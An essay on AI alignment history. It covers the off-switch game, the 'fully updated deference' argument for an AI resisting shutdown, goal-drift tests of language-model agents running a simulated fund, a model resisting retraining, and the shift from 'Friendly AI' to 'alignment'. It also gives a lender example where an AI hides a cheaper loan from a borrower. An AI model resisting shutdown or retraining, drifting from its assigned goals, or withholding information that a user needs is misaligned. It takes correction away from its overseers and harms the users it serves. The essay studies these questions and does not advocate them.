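In the last case, the AI does better to ignore the person, and sometimes people would want it to. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not give the toddler an off switch. But an AI that was wrongly as certain about adults would ignore them too.

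Yudkowsky and others at MIRI raised a further objection, which they call the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it with an AI that has wrongly learned that people want the universe full of paperclips in their favourite colour. Suppose the AI doesn't yet know the colour and thinks red and blue are equally likely. It values a universe full of paperclips at 100 if they are the right colour and at 0 if they are not. If people shut it down, they will build their own future with plenty of their favourite colour in it, and the AI values that future at 60.

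- **Guess the colour:** 50
- **Let people shut it down:** 60
- **Resist, find out the colour, then make the paperclips:** nearly 100

With only the first two options, the AI would let people shut it down, but the third option is better than either. Once the AI has learned all it can about the colour, it has no further reason to defer to anyone. Because it can foresee this, it has a reason to resist now.

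In an exchange that Astral Codex Ten published, Russell replied that an AI could become certain of such a terrible goal only if its makers had given every better goal a probability of zero at the start. He added that if the AI's final goal was only slightly wrong, so that people got 99.9 per cent of the possible benefit, they would probably still do much better than by their own efforts. He also rejected the complaint that a rule for learning values just moves the problem up a level, arguing that writing an algorithm for square roots is real progress over guessing the square root of a trillion-digit number.

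Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human values is probably much simpler than a list of them. But he thought that any rule anyone could state at the time would lead the AI far from true human values by the point where it had nothing more worth learning. An AI can reach that point while still uncertain, if it expects that no further evidence would be worth gathering. It would then be safe to leave in charge if the rule was right, but it would not let anyone edit a line of the rule that was wrong.

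The disagreement is mostly about whether an AI could end up with a wrong picture of human preferences that no evidence would correct. Russell's figure of 99.9 per cent does not settle this, because a small error in a formula can have a large effect on the result. An AI that cared about every part of human values except liberty might get almost the whole formula right and still take away everyone's liberty. If the learning rule is sound, it hardly matters that the AI eventually stops deferring, since by then it knows what people want. But people want the power to correct an AI because they cannot be sure that they wrote a sound rule.

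Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, proposes that an AI should accept that its formula for learning from the programmers may itself be wrong, and should therefore let them observe and correct its behaviour. This doubt cannot be just one more probability in the formula, because the AI would then update on it and carry on as before.

### Could a steadfast AI ever reform?

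Mike Tintner, a member of a mailing list about the singularity, raised a different objection to stable goals, that they were incompatible with general intelligence. *The GOLEM Eats the Chinese Parent* records that he asked Goertzel why anyone would want a "steadfast" AI. People can go from religion to atheism, from totalitarianism to belief in free markets, or from extreme selfishness to extreme altruism. He argued that an AI that could not change its goals this drastically would be just a dressed-up narrow AI.

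Goertzel answered that an AI could keep its top-level goals and still be much more creative than people. He imagined a man whose only aim is to do what an alien god on a mountain wants. The god tells him to do new science, invent things, make art and help cure suffering, and gives him constant feedback. The man could be highly creative, but always in the god's service. In GOLEM, the goal evaluator corresponds to the god.

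This is a good answer to the claim that a steadfast AI could not be intelligent, but it does not show that the AI could reform. If the god started to demand cruelty, the man would become creatively cruel, and any moral improvement would have to come from the god.

But some of Tintner's conversions may not require a change in a person's deepest goals. Someone who gives up a religion because they have always wanted to believe what is true changes a great deal but keeps that aim. An AI with a fixed aim of finding out what is good could change in the same way, but one with a fixed aim of making paperclips could not. Tintner's list also includes a change from gluttony to anorexia, which shows that someone can revise their goals without improving them.

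### Goals in trained language models

The arguments so far concern an AI with a goal that someone can write down. Language models such as Claude and GPT have no written utility function. Training adjusts a vast number of parameters until the model tends to produce the kinds of answers its developers want, and nobody can point to the part that contains its goal. Researchers can instead give a model a goal in its instructions and test whether it keeps to that goal during a long task.

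Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured goal drift, an agent's tendency to move away from its original goal over time. They put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund and gave each a goal of either maximising profits or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. They then pressured the models towards the other goal for 30 simulated quarters, using news reports that rival funds were doing better and emails in which the fund's stakeholders and employees complained about its direction. No message contained a direct instruction to change the goal.

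The drift score compares the share of its budget that a model invests in line with its goal, with and without this pressure:

drift = share without pressure − share under pressure

Drift scores range from 0 (no drift) to 1 (the maximum). A model that normally puts 80 per cent of the budget into suitable companies but only 60 per cent under pressure scores 0.2. The researchers ran each test 20 times, with a different random selection of messages each time.

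When the prompt simply stated the goal, models told to maximise profits had drift scores between 0.51 and 0.93, and models told to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. A more forceful prompt, which instructed the model to pursue only its assigned goal and completely ignore the other, reduced drift significantly in every case.

In another test, the model had to pursue a temporary goal before returning to its main one. For example, it might build up the fund's profits until the fund was large enough, then switch to reducing emissions. All the models drifted more the longer they had spent on the temporary goal. The best performer, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extra supporting software, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the hardest setting. Arike and colleagues found signs that models become more prone to repeating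 patterns as the text they are processing grows, which might explain part of the drift.

The four models date from 2024 and are far behind current ones, so the scores don't show how much today's agents drift. Drift still seems to be a problem, judging by the subtitle of *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), "Contextual Pressure Can Undermine Agentic Goals".

These experiments measure a weaker kind of stability than Yudkowsky wanted to prove. The models never rewrote themselves and their settings stayed the same, yet their behaviour moved away from the stated goal. The scores are also weak evidence of whether the models shared human values. Many people would prefer a fund manager who drifted from profits towards lower emissions to one who did the opposite. A manager who changes course after stakeholders complain might be accepting correction, but the test counts this as drift because it measures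 behaviour against the first instruction.

An experiment on Claude 3 Opus, published by Greenblatt and colleagues in 2024, also provides some evidence that a trained model may resist retraining.

None of these results proves how a model would behave in every situation. A model with a drift score of 0 in 20 runs could still drift in the next one. The forceful prompt worked for both the profit goal and the lower-emissions goal, so a goal does not have to be good for a model to hold to it.

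## Whether the double meaning misleads, and how "alignment" inherited it

Chris Hallquist thought people who used "Friendly AI" were losing track of which meaning they intended. In May 2012 he wrote the LessWrong post *Work harder on tabooing "Friendly AI"* (on that forum, to "taboo" a word is to replace it with what you mean by it). He had been puzzled by Muehlhauser's remark that Friendly AI might be incoherent and impossible. If "Friendly" meant beneficial on the whole, as it did on the Singularity Institute's website, the remark implied that the idea of a beneficial AI might make no sense, and Hallquist was sure Muehlhauser did not mean that.

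### Two papers that depart from their own definitions

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's paper on Oracle AI defines Friendly AI as AI designed to be low-risk. It later argues that anyone who could design a friendly oracle could most likely design a friendly AI of any kind, so there would be no need to build only oracles. As Hallquist points out, this does not follow if "friendly" means low-risk. An oracle might be low-risk only because it can do nothing except print answers, and that restriction would not help anyone build a safe AI to run power stations. The argument does make sense if the oracle is friendly because of its utility function, since designers who could write a goal that kept an AI in its box could probably write one that made it safe without the box.

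Armstrong confirmed this in a comment. He apologised if the paper was unclear and explained that its definition assumed an AI with a utility function.

Hallquist's other example is Muehlhauser and Salamon's paper, which defines a Friendly AI as one with a stable, desirable utility function. The paper later seems to exclude oracles and "Nanny AI", Goertzel's idea for an AI that would watch over humanity and hold back dangerous technology for a time. Hallquist saw no reason why either could not have such a utility function. He suspected that the paper had moved to a stricter sense of the term, in which the utility function must come close to an ideal extrapolation of human values.

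One commenter's simpler explanation was that oracles and nannies are not *always* Friendly, so building one is not enough. This explanation fits the paper's definition, so the example is weaker than the one about oracles.

Muehlhauser's reply was less successful. He argued that a Nanny AI would really be a full-blown Friendly AI because the paper had called it possibly "FAI-complete". But the paper used that term to mean that building a Nanny AI may require solving all the problems of building a Friendly AI. As Hallquist answered, this shows at most that people who can build a Nanny AI can also build a Friendly AI. The two can still be different, just as a jet fighter is not an airliner even though a company that can build the fighter can probably build the airliner.

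### How the meaning can change in mid-argument

Hallquist did not write out an argument that slides from a broad definition to a narrow one, but it might go like this:

1. A superintelligent AI that is not Friendly would probably be a disaster for humanity.
2. So anyone who builds a superintelligent AI must make sure it is Friendly.
3. A Friendly AI is an AI with a stable, desirable utility function.
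4. So anyone who builds a superintelligent AI must give it a stable, desirable utility function.

In steps 1 and 2, "Friendly" means safe or beneficial, but from step 3 on it refers to a particular kind of design. Using the narrow meaning throughout would avoid this change. Step 1 would then be the claim that any superintelligent AI without a stable, desirable utility function would probably be a disaster, which may be true but is almost the same as the conclusion.

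This matters for Karnofsky's proposal to build "tool" AI, which would work like Google Maps. The program scores possible routes, shows the user the best one and has no aims of its own. According to *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he considered such an AI neither Friendly nor Unfriendly, because it has no utility function driving it. If "Friendly" just means low-risk, a safe tool would satisfy step 2. Step 4 rules it out, although nothing in the argument shows that tools are dangerous. Yudkowsky had separate reasons to distrust AI that only gives advice, such as the possibility that it recommends a cancer cure that makes everyone infertile, but the change of meaning would let someone reject tool AI without considering them.

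The broad and strict senses also differ in one of Yudkowsky's stories, in which an AI gives people partners who suit them better but takes them away from the partners they had. He presented this as a failure, yet a comment under Hallquist's post quotes him as saying he would probably press a button to swap our world for that one, because people are dying now. He apparently thought the AI's world was better than ours but still not what a Friendly AI should produce.

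Hallquist quotes nobody who makes the four-step argument, and only the oracle paper's change of meaning affects a conclusion. So there is good evidence that the double meaning confused careful readers, but little evidence that it led anyone to choose the wrong research.

### Five questions instead of one word

John Maxwell, another commenter, thought the confusion was easy to clear up. He replaced the term with five questions:

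- Will creating this AI lead to good consequences?
- To what extent does it have a utility function?
- How can we define humanity's utility function?
- How closely does the AI's utility function match that definition?
- Is the AI's utility function stable?

For the paperclip AI, the answer to the first question is "no", to the second "completely", to the fourth "hardly at all", and to the fifth "yes". Karnofsky's tool might have good or bad consequences depending on who used it, and the last two questions don't apply to it because it has no utility function. We can describe both AIs without deciding whether either is "Friendly".

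Maxwell's list is the most useful of the replies. It stops people from using a definition to hide the question of what humanity's utility function is, or whether there is one, though it does not answer that question. He also noticed a problem with stability. As he understood the institute's position, an AI's utility function could change as long as it only ever moved closer to humanity's, and he did not see how anyone could reliably expect that.

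The second question on the list led to a long argument. Tim Tyler claimed that a utility function can describe the actions of any agent that a computer could simulate. A commenter called Manfred imagined a machine that wants to go from A to B, from B to C, and from C back to A. Tyler replied with a function that gives B the top score when the machine is at A, C when it is at B, and A when it is at C.

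Tyler's function for this machine never changes, but it would be just as natural to say that the machine's goal changes after every move. Richard Kennaway objected that anyone can watch what an agent does, then give that action a score of 1 and everything else 0. Tyler answered that he started from a working model of the agent and did not need to wait for its choice. But if functions of the kind Kennaway described were allowed, every AI would have a stable utility function, even an AI whose goal drifted from paperclips to staples. A definition that requires a stable utility function must therefore mean one that the AI uses to make its choices.

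### Was the vagueness deliberate?

Phil Goetz wrote that the purpose of the term "Friendly AI" was to get people to agree that Friendly AI was good "before they know what it means".

A commenter called fubarobfusco replied by comparing Friendly AI to quicksort, a well-known method for sorting a list. To know exactly what quicksort is, you have to know how to do it, but people could have wanted a fast way to sort a list before anyone had invented quicksort. In the same way, people can want a Friendly AI without yet having the design for one. They might even want something impossible, such as a program that can tell whether any given program will ever stop.

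Goetz answered that "Friendly AI" corresponds to the sorted list people want from quicksort, not to quicksort itself. He was right, and this limits what the comparison can show. We can name a goal before we know how to reach it, but the name has to refer to one goal. Suppose someone asks for a program to sort the numbers 10, 9 and 2. Sorting them numerically gives 2, 9, 10, but sorting them alphabetically, as text, gives 10, 2, 9. A programmer who doesn't know which order the customer wants is missing part of the goal as well as the method. People who wanted a Friendly AI were often in this position, since some wanted an AI that people would survive and others wanted the best possible future.

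Goetz offered no evidence for his claim about motives. Yudkowsky had published several definitions and had capitalised the word to separate it from its everyday meaning, which suggests he wasn't trying to stop people from thinking about it. Still, a pleasant name can win agreement even if nobody chose it for that reason, since few people would say they were against friendly AI.

### From "Friendly AI" to "alignment"

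The institute, by then called MIRI, was still using the term "Friendly AI" in October 2013, when Yudkowsky planned to write up the field's open problems, according to a transcript published by Open Philanthropy. It changed the term a year later. In *When was the term AI alignment coined*, an online discussion, someone who worked on MIRI's research agenda reports that drafts from 23 October 2014 used "Friendly AI" and drafts from 20 November used "aligned AI".

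Between those dates, on 14 November, the website Edge published Russell (2014), *Of myths and moonshine*. Russell warned that an AI's utility function might not match the values of the human race. He wanted his field to build intelligence that was "provably aligned with human values" instead of pursuing pure intelligence. Yudkowsky's 2005 definition had also required a proof, but only that an AI would obey an invariant, whatever it was. The proof Russell wanted would require someone to define human values first.

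The dates fit the MIRI writer's memory that Russell suggested the term to the institute in 2014, before anyone used it publicly. But another participant in the same discussion asked Russell, who said he had not coined the name of the problem. MIRI's earlier drafts also contained phrases such as "reliably aligned with the intentions of its programmers", so MIRI was using the word before it became a name. Dalrymple, in an answer to *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, traces the name from Russell's essay through Rob Bensinger of MIRI to Yudkowsky in 2015 and Paul Christiano in 2016.

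People gave several reasons for the change:

- **The old word confused people.** A reader's comment quoted in Language Log's *Interpersonal and socio-cultural alignment* (2025) recalls that "friendly AI" meant something quite different from its plain meaning.
- **"Control problem" sounded hostile.** This was another candidate. Yudkowsky (2015), in *AI alignment*, compared an AI to a rocket that its builders have to point in some direction. "Control" suggested to him that the rocket was already pointing the wrong way and people had to wrestle with it.
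- **"Value alignment" was too narrow.** The MIRI writer explains that the institute left out "value" so that people would not mistake the problem of teaching an AI what to value for the whole problem.

The rocket comparison shows why "alignment" did not remove the old ambiguity, since builders can point a rocket accurately at either the Moon or a city.

### The first definition of "aligned"

MIRI published its new agenda on 23 December 2014 and announced it in *Our new technical research agenda overview*. In the agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) call a smarter-than-human system aligned if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". This is close to the combined reading of "Friendly AI", because "reliably" covers much of what people wanted from stability and "beneficial" covers values.

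The agenda divides the work into three challenges: learning how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, how to specify beneficial goals formally, and how to make the agent help its programmers correct their mistakes. Soares and Fallenstein say that solving the first would provide a design that is "alignable in the first place".

But they do not keep to their own definition. A page into the agenda, they write that reliable, error-tolerant designs are only beneficial if they are "aligned with human interests". In this sentence, an agent can be reliable without being aligned, so "aligned" now means only that its goals are good. Two years earlier, Hallquist had found the same kind of shift in the oracle paper.

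The meaning changed again in MIRI's next agenda, where Taylor and colleagues (2016) used "aligned" as shorthand for being aligned with the interests of an AI's operators. They also described some objective functions as "imperfectly aligned", which makes alignment a matter of degree and a property of the goal rather than the whole system.

### Aligned with whom?

Christiano's 2018 essay *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* gave the narrower definition that many researchers now use, in which an AI is aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. An assistant that tries to book the right flight but misreads the date is aligned in this sense, because its mistake is one of competence. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) instead addresses how to build agents that "behave in accordance with the user's intentions". An assistant that books the wrong flight does not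 meet that standard, even if it was trying to book the right one.

Neither definition requires the operator or user to want anything good. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, accounted for this in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) by dividing alignment into the technical question of how to build values into an AI so that it reliably acts on them and the normative question of which values to choose. He did not think the two questions were entirely separate, since the way people build an AI may make some values easier to build in than others. He also argued that people who disagree about morality need fair principles for choosing an AI's values.

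More recent uses still differ. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind researchers count an AI as misaligned when it knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. The 2025 paper on the off-switch game restates Russell's principles as making human preferences the AI's only objective. Yudkowsky's page *AI alignment*, now hosted on LessWrong, uses the term for building AI systems that produce good outcomes when people run them.

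Suppose a lender uses an AI to advise borrowers. A woman needs £300 for her rent. The lender's loan would cost her £90 in interest, while a nearby credit union would charge £10. The lender wants the AI to recommend its own loan and not mention the credit union, and the AI tries to do this and succeeds.

| Definition | Is the AI aligned? |
|---|---|
| It reliably pursues beneficial goals (Soares and Fallenstein) | No, because its goal harms borrowers |
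| It tries to do what its operator wants (Christiano) | Yes, because the lender is the operator |
| It behaves as its user intends (*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*) | Yes if the user is the lender, no if it is the borrower |
| It does not knowingly cause harm its developer did not intend (Google DeepMind) | It depends on what the developer intended |
| Running it produces a good outcome (Yudkowsky) | No, because the borrower loses £80 |

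These answers differ mainly because the definitions name different people. Disputes about "alignment" are more about whose intentions or values the AI should serve, whereas the usual dispute about "Friendly AI" was whether the term meant keeping a goal or having a good one. How long the AI is likely to keep its goal doesn't affect the answers in the table, except that "reliably" in the first row might rule out an AI that was about to change.

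### Aimability and goalcraft

*"AI Alignment" is a Dangerously Overloaded Term* proposes replacing "alignment" with two terms. "Aimability" is the ability to make an AI do what its creator, owner or user intends, whether that is good or bad. "Goalcraft" is the work of choosing goals that would lead to the best outcomes. The post argues that almost all technical alignment work is in practice work on aimability.

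Aimability is not the same as goal stability, though the division between aimability and goalcraft resembles the old one between stability and values. If an AI's makers write down the wrong goal by mistake, aimability has failed even if that goal is perfectly stable. Of Yudkowsky's four problems from 2005, aimability covers roughly the first three, and goalcraft is the fourth.

A modern version of the four-step argument might say that an unaligned superintelligence would be a disaster, that a company has aligned its AI, and that the company has therefore avoided the disaster. If "aligned" in the second step means that the AI does what the company wants, the conclusion follows only if the company wants something safe. This mistake could do more harm than the one Hallquist described, because companies now train and sell powerful AI systems and have an interest in calling them aligned.

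Some people who prefer the word "alignment" accept that it is ambiguous. In *Don't call it AI alignment*, an online discussion, Bensinger defends "AI alignment" as a name for the technical side of getting good outcomes from AI, but admits that this conflicts with how Russell and Christiano use "alignment". Another passage in the discussion defines alignment as getting an AI to produce "all and only the outcomes their creators want", a definition the lender's AI might satisfy.

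### Where goal stability and "Friendly AI" went

Researchers now usually discuss goal stability under its own names, as tiling, goal drift or safe self-improvement, and someone can work on alignment for years without proving anything about an AI that rewrites itself. The two meanings had begun to separate before "alignment" replaced "Friendly AI" as the name. Hallquist hoped that a forthcoming article by Muehlhauser and Bostrom would settle what "Friendly AI" meant. The published article used the term for an AI with human, or at least humane, values in its utility function. Its list of research questions included, as a separate item, how such an AI could keep its goals when its model of the world changed.

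The separation is not complete, since Gumbau Mezquita's 2026 paper treats an AI's safety after self-modification as the "dynamic" part of alignment.

"Friendly AI" now appears mostly in older writing and in accounts of the field's history. *AI alignment* lists it among terms that people "have" used, and the comment on Language Log refers to it in the past tense. *"AI Alignment" is a Dangerously Overloaded Term* uses the old terms only to explain new ones. It matches failures of aimability with Yudkowsky's "technical failures" and goalcraft with "Friendliness content", so the old term still covers both the engineering and the choice of values.
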